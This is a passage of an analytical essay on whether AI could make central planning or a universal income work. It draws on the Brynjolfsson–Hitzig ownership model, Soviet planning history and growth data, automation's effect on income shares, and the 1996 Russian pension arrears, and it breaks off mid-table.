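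Robson and Tosi argue on a University at Buffalo site that planners cannot obtain some of the information they need, even with AI. Their argument is most convincing for products and tastes that do not yet exist. AI can invent products, and it may predict buyers' reactions well enough to discard many bad ideas, but someone still has to make the products and offer them to people who can refuse them.

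A planned economy could run such trials. How many good ideas it missed would depend partly on how many people could approve one. If each backer has a 20 percent chance of funding an odd but good idea, a single ministry will fund it 20 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten independent backers will is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Ten backers will also fund more bad ideas, so the advantage depends on stopping failures quickly. If all ten relied on the same AI model for advice, they might all reject the same ideas, and the chance could fall back towards 20 percent. Even without a planner, a market economy that used one model everywhere could lose much of its advantage in discovery.

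### When should head office own the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask how AI changes the case for central control. Their model has a head office and two local managers, who might each run a café. Ownership matters because contracts can't cover everything. For example, no contract can make a manager learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat, so she will put in the effort only if she profits from it.

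Each party first decides how much effort to invest. They then produce together and bargain over the proceeds, and what each receives depends on what it could earn without the others. A manager can carry on alone if bargaining fails when she owns her café, but not when head office owns it.

The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could have formed. Head office and the two managers can arrive in six orders. The managers cannot team up without head office, so a manager works alone if she arrives before it, which happens in three orders (a weight of 1/2). She joins head office before the other manager does in one order (1/6) and completes the group in two (1/3).

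Two numbers decide the result:

- *λ* is the factor by which joint control of both cafés multiplies the value of a manager's effort.
- *α* is the share of her effort's value that she can earn without head office.

Suppose a little extra effort by a manager is worth 60 when she works with head office and only her own café is involved, and *λ* is 1.5. If head office owns both cafés, the effort is worth 90 in the case with weight 1/6, which brings her 15. She gets nothing for the cases where she is alone, because she has no café. If she owns her café, she gets 60 × 1/6 plus 60*α* × 1/2, or 10 + 30*α*. The comparison leaves out the case where the group is complete, because it adds the same amount either way.

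Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when *λ*/6 is greater than 1/6 + *α*/2. Multiplying by 6 gives the condition that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig derive:

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Head office always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. When the condition holds, everyone invests more under central ownership and the total is higher. The table shows the manager's reward when *λ* is 1.5.

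| | *α* = 0.1 | *α* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| She owns the café | 13 | 19 |
| Head office owns it and has her local knowledge | 15 | 15 |
| Head office owns it, but only she has the knowledge | 10 | 10 |
| Level that *λ* must exceed | 1.3 | 1.9 |

A *λ* of 1.5 passes the test when *α* is 0.1, so head office should own the cafés. It fails when *α* is 0.3, but head office ownership might still be better, because its extra investment could outweigh what the managers hold back.

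The third row is Hayek's case. If a café is useless without its manager's tacit knowledge, head office gains nothing from controlling the other café when its manager is absent. The factor of 1.5 disappears and the manager's reward falls to 10. Head office invests the same amount whoever owns the cafés, so local ownership is better at any *α* above zero.

AI can change this by learning from till receipts, conversations and the habits of skilled staff, and turning the manager's knowledge into data that head office can own and copy. That moves the cafés from the third row to the second. With *α* at 0.1, head office replaces the manager as the better owner, although the cafés and their customers are the same as before.

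Head office also has to be able to use the data. For *N* similar cafés, of which it can handle only *K* at once, the condition becomes:

*λ* > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1))

If there are 100 cafés, *α* is 0.1 and *λ* is still 1.5, head office must be able to handle at least 74 cafés to pass. AI also raises *K*, because it can process far more information than a human manager can.

### From a café chain to a country

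The model describes a firm, which is very different from a national plan. A café chain buys flour at market prices and competes for customers who can eat elsewhere. In the model, the parties also choose the ownership arrangement together at the start. A national planner who owned every café and every mill would have no outside prices for flour, and the managers would have no other employer. Avi Goldfarb, an economist who discussed the paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), has "quibbles" with using the model to draw conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

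Goldfarb mainly replies, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that AI could just as well move power away from the centre. Headquarters staff hold much tacit knowledge, in marketing or supply chains, while many local decisions are already written down in franchise manuals. With AI, for example, an independent restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain. Goldfarb also expects the technology to spread quickly, and notes that 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024.

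In the model's terms, which Goldfarb does not use, such tools raise *α* because managers can do more without head office. If AI gave head office the managers' knowledge but also raised *α* from 0.1 to 0.3, the café would no longer pass the test. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can favour decentralisation when head office's own knowledge becomes easy to copy. They still expect more centralisation overall, and point out that the four largest American retailers increased their share of sales from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. That growth came mostly before modern AI and had other causes, such as the buying power of large chains, so it is weak evidence about which effect will be stronger.

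The economist Daron Acemoglu rejected "AI socialism" in Project Syndicate in 2023 as a superficial critique of Hayek. He doubted that an AI could do everything a market does with information, and thought that even if it could, giving one central authority so much power would be a major danger.

### A planner that won every simulation

Fernández Salguero tested a planner against markets in simulated economies with 150 sectors, 140 firms and ten regions. The planner's estimates of demand were off by about 3 percent on average. It calculated the output needed in every sector and gave priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjusted output and prices over ten rounds. A "meta-market" added stronger hedging and steadier prices. A separate program then scored the results by combining eleven kinds of harm, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, using 25 sets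 of weights.

| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| 5 further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 extra economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner outperformed the market in every economy, even under the combination of cyberattacks, corruption and other disruptions that a search program found most damaging to the planner. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8 percent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 percent under the market.

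Fernández Salguero himself explains why these results do not show that planning works better. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, which left 61 of the 150 sectors without a firm in a typical economy. Firms could not enter an empty sector to earn a profit, but the planner could supply every sector. The planner also had priority rules for essential goods, while the market had no reserves or emergency purchasing, and the program set the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Despite the paper's title, the simulation contains no polycentric planner, meaning one with several partly independent centres.

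For the calculation debate, the program's most important flaw is that it gave the planner most of the knowledge Hayek said a planner could not have: the full table of what each sector needs from the others, every sector's capacity, and a signal based on local information. The simulation did include a test of false reports, in which exaggerating one's needs was not worthwhile. But the auditors in that test had their own estimate of the true need and imposed heavy penalties. Gosplan had no independent estimate of what each factory could make, and would have had much less trouble with its managers if it had.

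### What Chinese economists have proposed

Vesti.ru also reported on 13 August 2026 that Chinese economists, some with links to state planning, see AI as a cure for the shortages of planned economies. The article doesn't name the economists. It credits The Economist for the claim and refers readers to the Russian business publisher RBC for details. One passage closely follows Acemoglu's 2023 column, which argued against the idea.

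The Economist did publish an editorial about AI and Chinese communism on 6 August, but it made a different argument. *AI kan hota Kinas kommunistparti* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the editorial presented AI as a political risk for the ruling party because of its far-reaching effects on society. Vesti.ru's article is therefore weak evidence that anyone in the Chinese government intends to plan the economy with AI.

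Chinese scholars discussed the idea earlier. Boing Boing (2017) described a proposal by researchers in Sichuan to regulate production with data while the state owned all substantial assets. The researchers acknowledged that this would require constant surveillance of everyone taking part. The British writer Paul Mason had suggested that planners could use anonymous data instead, but Boing Boing considered this an unsolved technical problem. The legal scholar Feng Xiang, whom Robson and Tosi quote, called AI the first real alternative to market signals.

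Other Chinese writers on AI and communism have focused more on ownership. The Fudan University economist Kou Zonglai (2018), in *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗?* ("AI has arrived, can communism be far off?"), argued that reaching Marx's higher phase would mean resolving the conflict between social production and private ownership. Pearls and Irritations' *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* describes academics loyal to the party who are confident that the state knows how to direct investment and cite electric vehicles and microchips as evidence. Those successes show that a state can pick some industries well, but not that it could do without prices, because Chinese firms in both industries still sell in markets.

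### Cash leaves the choice to the recipient

An income guarantee raises the same problem of knowledge on a smaller scale. Even officials who take no favours have to know what each household needs if they provide for it in kind, while a cash payment requires them to settle only one number. (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention universal dividends only in passing, and do not compare cash with provision in kind.)

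Suppose the government gives each of two households 50 units of food and 50 of heating, and every unit costs the same. One household, a large family in a well-insulated flat, would prefer 70 of food and 30 of heating. The other, an elderly couple in a draughty house, would prefer the reverse. The government has provided the right totals, 100 of each, but each household has the wrong mix. If each received the same value in cash, both could buy what they wanted without the country producing anything more.

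An AI could ask every household what it needs, but people have a reason to exaggerate if they give up nothing by asking for more, as Soviet managers did when they ordered steel. The government could prevent this by giving everyone 100 points to divide among the goods on offer. It would then have to set a price in points for each good and raise the price of whatever ran short, so the points would work as money and the prices would be adjusted as Lange proposed.

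Provision in kind requires much less knowledge when people's needs are similar or when an expert can judge them better than the recipient. Nearly every child needs the same vaccines, and a surgeon knows better than the patient which operation will help. But tastes in food, clothes and furniture vary, and the recipient usually knows best.

Cash guides production only if firms can respond to what people buy. They could still do so if a sovereign wealth fund held half the shares in every AI company. But if one state agency owned the AI companies, the chip factories and the power stations, and moved goods between them by order, nobody would know what a chip was worth in its next best use, even though households could still choose what to buy.

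## Why did the promised abundance not arrive, and could automation bring it?

In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party promised its citizens free housing, transport and meals within about twenty years. It could not deliver them because economic growth slowed and farms never produced enough. Economists still disagree about why growth slowed. One explanation is that machines were a poor replacement for scarce workers, a problem that automation could remove. Another is that the state wasted its investment, which could also happen in an automated economy.

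### Communism by 1980

Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, presented the party's Third Programme to a congress in Moscow on 18 October 1961. The speech appears in *Communism—Peace and Happiness for the Peoples* (Khrushchov, 1963), the official English edition. Khrushchev promised that by 1980 every family would have a separate, rent-free flat and public transport would be free. Free meals at work would begin in the 1970s, and the working week would fall to 35 hours or less within ten years. This required national income to grow fivefold in twenty years, or 8.4 percent a year.

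The free goods were to come from the public consumption funds, also called social consumption funds. These covered what people received regardless of how much they worked, such as schooling, medical care and pensions. Khrushchev planned to increase the funds from 24.5 billion roubles in 1960 to between 255 and 265 billion in 1980. About half of people's total income would then have come from wages and half from the funds, which would have resembled what are now called universal basic services.

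This was still not an income guarantee, because adults had to work. Russia had issued a decree against "parasites" five months before Khrushchev spoke. He refused to hurry towards Marx's higher phase of communism. Until people felt work to be a vital necessity, he said, sharing goods by need would be "outright levelling that would disrupt production". Wages would remain the main source of income for the next twenty years.

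The promises were older than Khrushchev's leadership. *Building communism by numbers*, by Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger, traces them to drafts that Stalin commissioned in the 1930s and 1940s. A 1938 draft would have made bread free first, then vegetables, dairy products and meat, and eventually clothes and shoes. Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" beside a passage predicting that the state would wither away. In 1947 a member of a new drafting group wanted to put education, health, cinemas and resorts first. Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, asked whether people were to get cinemas and sanatoriums before bread.

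About a hundred economists, philosophers and statisticians helped write the 1961 version at a sanatorium outside Moscow. Khrushchev then dictated 46 pages of changes. He warned against promises the party could not keep, but insisted on the claim that Soviet output per head would overtake America's by 1970.

### Needs by the kilogram

A state that distributes goods by need has to decide how much people need. Soviet economists set "scientifically grounded norms" for the amount of each good per person. The table gives some of the food norms from the long-term plan of 1960, as Fokin and colleagues report them. The last column comes from official Soviet statistics, which counted fat and offal as meat.

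| Per person per year | Consumption in 1958 | Norm | Target year | Consumption in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 32 kg | 85 kg | 1975 | 58 kg |
| Eggs | 113 | 394 | 1975 | 239 |
| Sugar | 25 kg | 43 kg | 1980 | 44 kg |
| Vegetables | 74 kg | 148 kg | 1980 | 97 kg |
| Fruit | 10 kg | 106 kg | 1980 | 38 kg |

Planners also wanted people to eat less bread and fewer potatoes. They assumed 3.2 people per household and planned a television, a radio, a refrigerator and a sewing machine for every family by 1980. Most families would also get a washing machine, yet the same plan called for seven times as many public canteens, laundries and dry cleaners. Fokin and colleagues think the leaders planned for both home appliances and public services because they had no settled idea of everyday life under communism.

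The norms made abundance a finite goal. They replaced the general idea of having enough, which nobody can measure, with targets that a statistician can check, such as eating 85 kg of meat. This worked only if the state also decided which wishes counted as needs. In 1947 one group of drafters proposed making cars, musical instruments, porcelain and jewellery for everyone's varied tastes, and a colleague dismissed the passage as ill-conceived. The 1961 programme treated luxury and caprice as remnants of the exploiting classes.

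Norms were also a poor guide for industry. Fokin and colleagues point out that neither Soviet nor Western economists of the time had a practical theory of how households divide their spending among many goods as incomes and prices change. So planners could set a norm for fruit without knowing how much fruit people would buy at a given price, or what else they would buy less of as a result.

### What "free" was worth

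Six days after the speech, the CIA assessed its promises in *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* (1961). It thought the Soviet Union might well reach its broad industrial goal but was not at all likely to keep its promises on farming and consumer goods. Industry as a whole was to grow sixfold and consumer industries only fivefold, so consumers would receive a smaller share of output than the 60 percent they had in 1961. Khrushchev had promised incomes 75 percent above those of American working people in 1961, but the CIA calculated that even if the country met every target, its standard of living would be slightly more than half the American level of 1960.

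The CIA analysts were also unimpressed by the free goods, and called the choice of whether to charge for them "mainly a bookkeeping problem". The items that would become free took only slightly more than 10 percent of consumer spending in 1960, because the state already paid most of their cost out of indirect taxes. Suppose a family spends 100 roubles a month, 10 of them on rent, fares and similar items. If the state makes those items free and recovers the money by taxing shop goods, the goods that used to cost the family 90 roubles now cost 100, and it consumes exactly what it did before.

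That is true of the average family, but other households would notice a difference, because free provision changes who gets the output even when it doesn't increase the total. A couple with four children in a large flat would gain, for example, while a single worker in a rented room would lose.

In 1980 Soviet families still paid rent and fares and bought their own lunches. These were cheap, but many families were still waiting for a flat. They ate much better than in 1958, as the table shows, and the CIA analysts had expected people to be better off. The country met the norm for sugar, but reached about two thirds of the norm for meat and little more than a third for fruit. The next party programme, in 1986, described the years after 1961 as a success in which the country had "entered the stage of developed socialism" (CPSU, the Communist Party of the Soviet Union).

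Fokin and colleagues argue that the published figures made later reforms harder. The party could not lower a target without admitting failure, and a government that had promised ever cheaper goods could hardly let prices rise. A government that promised a fixed UBI for decades ahead could face the same problem if machines produced less than it expected. (Fokin and colleagues do not discuss UBI.)

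### More machines for the same workers

The programme depended on machines to make up for slow growth in the labour force. Khrushchev planned to invest about 2,000 billion roubles over the twenty years, six times as much as in the whole Soviet period before it. Industry was to receive more than 12,000 automatic and semi-automatic production lines in 1980, compared with just over 200 in 1960. The CIA analysts calculated that investment would have to grow by at least 10 percent a year, while the labour force would grow by 1.7 percent.

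Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily machines can take the place of workers. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 0.4 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.4.

Khrushchev said in his speech that ploughing a million hectares in the autumn took 6,600 standard tractors and 13,200 drivers on two shifts, but would take only 2,400 tractors and 4,800 drivers with a new, more powerful model. A farm with no spare drivers gained nothing from a second standard tractor, but a more powerful tractor could replace a driver. The elasticity therefore depends partly on which machines a country builds.

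A common way to put this into a formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. With equal weights on capital *K* and labour *L*, output is:

*Y* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity

An elasticity of 0.4 makes *ρ* equal to −1.5. One unit of capital and one of labour produce an output of 1. If capital doubles and labour stays the same, the capital term in the brackets becomes 2 to the power of −1.5, or 0.354, and the labour term stays at 1. Their average is 0.677, so output is 0.677 to the power of −1/1.5, or 1.30. The table continues the calculation and compares it with higher elasticities.

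| Capital | Output, elasticity 0.4 | Output, elasticity 0.75 | Output, perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 1.85 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 1.54 | 2.37 | 4.50 |
| No limit | 1.59 | 8.00 | No ceiling |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.4, the first doubling of capital adds 30 percent to output and the second adds only 13 percent. Output never passes 1.59 times its starting level, however many machines the country builds, because there is nobody to run the extra ones. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, every extra machine adds as much as the one before.

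Martin Weitzman explained the Soviet slowdown this way in 1970. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, supported his explanation with data covering a longer period. They found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. The Soviet Union had relied on accumulating capital no more than Japan or South Korea had, but each addition to its capital raised output by less than the one before. According to Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, a review of the dispute, they estimated the elasticity of substitution at 0.37. They also found that productivity, meaning output relative to all inputs combined, grew steadily at about 1.1 percent a year in every decade.

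### Did productivity fail instead?

The finding of steady productivity growth depended on an error in Easterly and Fischer's equation, which Beare (2008) identified in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*. They had meant to let the rate of technical progress differ from decade to decade, but their formula also made the level of technology jump whenever the rate changed. For example, if technology improved by 3 percent a year for ten years and by 1 percent after that, it should be about 36 percent above its starting point in year 11. Their formula would apply the 1 percent rate to all eleven years and put it only 12 percent above. Soviet output had no such sudden drops, so the equation could fit the data only if the estimated rates were nearly equal.

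Saul sets out how the correction changed the results:

| | Original estimate | Beare's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Technical progress per year, 1950s | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 1960s | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 1970s | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1980–87 | 1.1% | −0.1% |

At an elasticity of 0.75 the ceiling in the earlier table is 8 instead of 1.59, and an economy would need a thousand times its original capital to reach even 6. A shortage of workers would then explain much less of the slowdown. But Beare's corrected estimates were also much less precise than the originals.

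Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism and changed their model, but still found a low elasticity of substitution. Saul notes that the new version also showed productivity growth falling strongly. By 2008, then, both sides had evidence that productivity growth had slowed, but they disagreed about whether poor substitution had also caused much of the decline in economic growth. The two causes are hard to separate using yearly figures for a single country from 1950 to 1987. Capital per worker rose almost every year, so a decline caused by too much capital looks much like one caused by productivity growth slowing over time. The estimate also depends on the data used. Saul got an elasticity of 0.69 with output and labour figures from the Conference Board, an American research organisation, instead of the CIA's.

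Other research gives more support to the productivity explanation. *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* puts productivity growth at 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s and below zero in the 1980s. A low elasticity may also be normal. *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2019) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but only 0.3 after correction for the tendency to publish high values and for weaknesses in data and method. If 0.3 is typical, poor substitution can slow growth anywhere that capital rises much faster than labour, so it cannot explain on its own why the Soviet Union did so much worse than other countries that invested heavily.

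The most specific account of what went wrong is Kukić (2023), *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, which measured the efficiency of labour and capital separately. Soviet labour efficiency rose for most of the postwar period and came closer to the American level, but capital efficiency fell, mainly because of structures such as factory buildings. Kukić suggests that a shortage of workers and bad investment policy left many of these structures unfinished and idle.

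That suggestion fits accounts from the time. Khrushchev complained in his 1961 speeches that officials scattered money among too many projects, and he suggested stopping most new construction for perhaps a year. The CIA analysts blamed the lack of any incentive to limit new projects and finish old ones promptly. Managers with soft budget constraints had good reason to start a new project before finishing the last one.

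How much automation could change depends on which of these causes mattered most. Robots that can replace workers raise the elasticity of substitution and remove the ceiling. They could also finish buildings that stood idle for lack of builders. But they would not stop a ministry from starting more projects than it could supply, such as ten data centres with enough chips for four. The evidence for falling productivity is strong enough that we cannot assume robots would have enabled Soviet planning to produce abundance.

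### When AI does the thinking

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use the same kind of function to work out who would earn the income in an automated economy. Their economy needs physical capital *K*, which includes computers and robots as well as buildings and ordinary machines, and cognitive work *S*, which tells the machines what to do:

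*Y* = (*αK*^*θ* + (1 − *α*)*S*^*θ*)^(1/*θ*)

They take *θ* to be negative, so capital and cognitive work are poor substitutes. A program is useless without a computer to run it, and a robot is useless without instructions. The cognitive work comes from humans, *H*, and from AI:

*S* = (*βH*^*ω* + (1 − *β*)*AI*^*ω*)^(1/*ω*)

The number *ω* measures how well AI replaces people. If it is below zero, AI is a tool that needs a human user, so human work remains the scarce input and keeps a large share of income. The share going to AI software eventually shrinks towards zero. The long-run result is the same if AI takes over some essential tasks completely but not others, because people move to the remaining tasks and their work there becomes valuable. If *ω* is between 0 and 1, AI can do every essential task without people, and physical capital becomes the scarce input.

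An example with invented numbers illustrates that last case. Hardware is fixed at 1, people supply 1 unit of cognitive work, and each unit of AI work counts the same as a unit of human work. Hardware and cognitive work have equal weights, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.4.

| AI work added | Output | Hardware's share of income | AI software's share | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
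| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.30 | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 1.47 | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| 15 | 1.57 | 98.5% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Output follows the same path as in the Soviet example, towards the same ceiling of 1.59, but now cognitive work is plentiful and hardware is scarce, so hardware earns nearly all the income. AI software's share rises at first and then falls, as Growiec and colleagues also expect. The important difference from the Soviet case is that robots can build more hardware, whereas Soviet planners could not manufacture workers. Once cognitive work is plentiful, doubling the hardware doubles output.

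In Growiec and colleagues' model, hardware's share approaches 100 percent only if AI keeps improving faster than people can build computers and robots. They also make the general assumption that capital and cognitive work grow at the same rate in the long run. If that held after full automation, their formula would give hardware a constant share below 100 percent, and the owners of AI software would get the rest.

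In both cases, people who live on wages lose their share, and who is rich depends on who owns capital. Growiec and colleagues cite American Gini coefficients, which range from 0 if everyone has the same to 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. As wages disappear, the distribution of income comes to resemble the distribution of capital.

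For the same reason, they expect a tax on the use of AI models to bring in less and less relative to the economy, and recommend taxing physical capital or giving everyone a share of it. They write that if every citizen owned an equal share of all physical capital, the result would be "fully automated luxury communism", an idea from Aaron Bastani's 2019 book. In their equations, a 100 percent tax on income from capital, paid out equally, produces the same incomes as equal ownership would, without changing who owns the machines. But they think owners would have more reason to evade the tax or move their capital abroad than under shared ownership.

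### What stays scarce

Even if AI software were free to copy, people would still need a rule for distributing the hardware that runs it. A chip being used to search for a new drug cannot generate somebody's film at the same time, so someone has to decide between the two uses or let people bid for the chip.

A society also has to choose between consuming its output and using it to build more machines. Suppose machines produce goods worth half their own value each year, a tenth of the machines wear out each year, and output starts at 100. If people consume 80 and invest 20, they only replace what wears out, and they can consume 80 every year. If they always consume half and invest half, output grows by 15 percent a year, and in the fifth year they consume more than 80. The wait is short, but the same argument for waiting applies again in the fifth year and every year after that.

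Soviet leaders made that kind of choice repeatedly. The CIA analysts observed that the 1961 programme committed productive capacity for twenty years "simply to building more productive capacity". Full automation would strengthen the case for delay, because extra machines would no longer run out of workers. People who lived on a dividend would need some say over how much of the output the owners or the government reinvested. (Growiec and colleagues do not discuss this problem.)

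Land and energy could become bottlenecks too. Growiec and colleagues leave both out of their equations, but note that data centres and factories need them. They cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of all income, a share that has hardly changed over time and may take a long time to rise. If robots made everything else cheap, though, landowners would eventually receive more of the income, for the same reason that owners of scarce hardware would. A land tax would then be useful, because nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it in response. But officials often find it hard to separate the value of land from that of the buildings on it.

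Some goods stay scarce no matter how productive machines become, because people want them partly for their rank or rarity. However many flats a city builds, only a few can have the best view, and a school cannot have every pupil come first. Soviet drafters left most such goods out of the norms, but this did not reduce demand for them.

Suppose a city has 100 flats overlooking the sea and 1,000 families want one. If everyone's income rises tenfold, there are still 100 flats, and their price can rise tenfold too. The city could let people bid for the flats, hold a lottery or keep a waiting list. If every family has the same dividend and no other income, bidding gives the flats to the families willing to give up the most for them. If 100 families own most of the machines, they can outbid the other 900 for every flat, even when nobody is short of food, clothes or medicine.

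## What power does a state have over people who live on what it pays?

A state that pays someone's whole income can punish that person by stopping the money, and under one-party rule no court or election can stop it. The state can also ruin people without meaning to if it runs short of money, as Russia did to many pensioners in 1996. Automation would make people even more dependent, because they cannot threaten to strike if nobody needs their work.

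### The only employer

Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army and then lost the struggle for power to Stalin, wrote *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936) in exile. In it, he said the party had expelled hundreds of thousands of members within a few months, including tens of thousands of "Trotskyists". The police arrested the most active, and Stalin, through the newspaper *Pravda*, advised local officials not to give the others work. Trotsky wrote that this meant slow starvation in a country where the state was the only employer, and that the old rule about those who do not work had been replaced by "who does not obey shall not eat".

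Friedrich Hayek made Trotsky's passage famous by quoting it in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). In the familiar version, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Evil of Leon Trotsky Revisited*, "opposition means death by slow starvation" wherever the state is the sole employer. In his book, Trotsky makes a narrower claim about people who had been expelled from the party and whom officials then refused to hire. A sole employer always has the power to treat its opponents this way, but it does not always use that power.

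People who are refused a job can still eat if they have savings, a vegetable plot or a relative with a wage. Trotsky reported that the authorities prosecuted relatives who helped exiles and treated mutual aid among opponents as a conspiracy. He was a bitter enemy of Stalin, and he acknowledged that only the police archives would reveal how many people had suffered. But his account shows that a state has to control much more than jobs before dismissal threatens someone's life.

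### Losing a profession, a flat or a city

After Stalin's death, communist governments in Europe more often forced opponents out of their professions than deprived them of all means of support. After Soviet-led troops ended the Prague Spring of 1968, the Czechoslovak authorities dismissed many reformers, and historians and journalists became stokers, window cleaners and night watchmen. People could also lose their jobs for signing Charter 77, a 1977 human rights declaration.

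Dismissed dissidents could find work such as stoking boilers partly because planned economies were short of labour. In the Soviet Union, those who failed to find a job also risked prosecution under the parasite laws. A state with automatic boilers would have no stoker's job to offer. Its opponents would depend entirely on the income guarantee, so it would matter whether officials could suspend it.

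Housing gave employers another hold over people. Kapstein and Milanovic write in *Dividing the Spoils* that workers in Russian enterprises depended on the director for flats, medical care and schools as well as their jobs. This dependence lasted into the early 1990s, when Russia already had competitive elections, and workers did little to restrain directors who were enriching themselves. One-party rule therefore cannot fully explain why workers did so little. People who would lose their home along with their job have a reason to keep quiet under any government, and workers in capitalist company towns had the same reason.

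The Soviet state also decided where people could live. It introduced internal passports in 1932 and required a permit to settle in a major city. People needed the permit to work there legally, and often needed a job to get the permit. Many released political prisoners could not return to Moscow or Leningrad. Most collective farmers had no passport until the 1970s.

A government can use access to benefits to control people without owning the factories. China's household registration still limits migrants' access to city schools and other services, although most city workers now have private employers. If a government paid a UBI only to people registered at an approved address, officials could use the register to control where people lived.

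### Owners without a title

Milovan Djilas, a Yugoslav communist leader who broke with his party, argued in *The New Class* (1957) that communist officials effectively owned state property, although the public held the legal title. He used a definition from Roman law, that an owner may use a thing, enjoy what it yields and dispose of it. The officials decided what a factory made and who received its income, and they took villas and cars for themselves.

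Trotsky had thought such a class was still forming. He wrote that the 1936 constitution created the political conditions for "the birth of a new possessing class", partly because it protected personal property. He expected the constitution to protect an official's car better than a peasant's wagon.

Officials had a weaker claim to state property than real owners would have had. An official could not sell a steelworks or leave it to a daughter, and usually lost the villa along with the post. This gave officials a reason to want legal title when the chance came in the 1990s.

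Djilas wrote about communist parties, but his definition is also useful for judging a sovereign wealth fund. A law may declare that every citizen owns an equal part of the fund, but if citizens cannot see its accounts, replace its managers or sue for an unpaid dividend, the managers have most of the powers of an owner. Norway's fund publishes its holdings and answers to an elected parliament, so Djilas's description fits it poorly.

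### When Russia stopped paying pensions

In 1996 the Russian state left many pensioners unpaid for months because it collected too little of the payroll tax that funded pensions, not because it wanted to punish them. Many enterprises under-reported their wages or did not pay the tax, and the government tolerated this.

Some pensioners received their money and others did not, so researchers could measure what happens when a state payment stops. Jensen and Richter (2004), in *The health implications of social security failure*, used a survey that followed the same people before, during and after the crisis. Richter (2004), in *Household welfare and income shocks: The case of Russia*, calls the method difference-in-differences, which compares the change among unpaid pensioners with the change among paid ones, as in this example with invented numbers.

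| Pensioners in poverty | Before the crisis | During the crisis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid on time | 20% | 24% | +4 points |
| Not paid | 20% | 44% | +24 points |
| **Effect of not being paid** | | | **+20 points** |

Subtracting the 4 points removes the effect of anything that everybody faced, such as rising food prices. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if all pensions had arrived. If the unpaid pensioners lived mostly in regions that were declining faster anyway, the estimate would be too high.

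Jensen and Richter found that the poverty rate doubled among the pensioners who went unpaid. These pensioners consumed fewer calories and less protein, used less medicine and medical care, and were 5 percent more likely to die in the two years after the crisis. In Richter's thesis, the decline in health and the higher risk of death occurred among elderly men.

Kovacheva and Niu (2011), in *The mental cost of pension loss*, studied the same crisis with a similar method. They found that unpaid pensioners and the people who lived with them became less satisfied with their lives, but they found no effect on how people rated their own health. This makes the evidence on health less clear than the evidence on poverty, though it does not rule out extra deaths, because people may not notice the damage from missed medicine until it is serious.

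Families replaced about a fifth of the lost pensions by working more and selling possessions. Jensen and Richter did not write about automation, but in a post-labour economy most people could not make up lost income by working more, so they would have to live on what they owned or on support from other people.

The government then struggled to catch up. President Boris Yeltsin promised in 1997 to clear the debt by 1 July. The Jamestown Foundation reported that the head of the Pension Fund put the debt at 17 trillion roubles in February and 10.5 trillion in May. By late 1998, according to Kapstein and Milanovic, it was 30.5 billion new roubles, equal to 30.5 trillion old ones because Russia had replaced every 1,000 old roubles with one new one. Prices had also risen, but the backlog was clearly large again.

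### Why pensioners' votes did not protect them

Pensioners made up about 40 percent of Russian voters, and they voted more often than other groups. Kapstein and Milanovic try to explain why the government could afford to neglect them. In their model, politicians win support from managers and workers by handing over state enterprises cheaply and letting them avoid tax. They win support from pensioners, and from others who live on public money, by paying them. Each tax break reduces what is left for pensions:

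money for pensions = (tax rate − tax break × privatised share of the economy) × national income

Suppose national income is 100 and the tax rate is 30 percent, so the government can spend 30. It then privatises half the economy and taxes the new owners at 10 percent. Revenue falls to 20, and pensions fall by a third. The table adds invented figures for how people vote.

| | Share of voters | Support before | Support after |
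|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and workers | 60% | 35% | 65% |
| Pensioners and others on transfers | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| **All voters** | | **47%** | **55%** |

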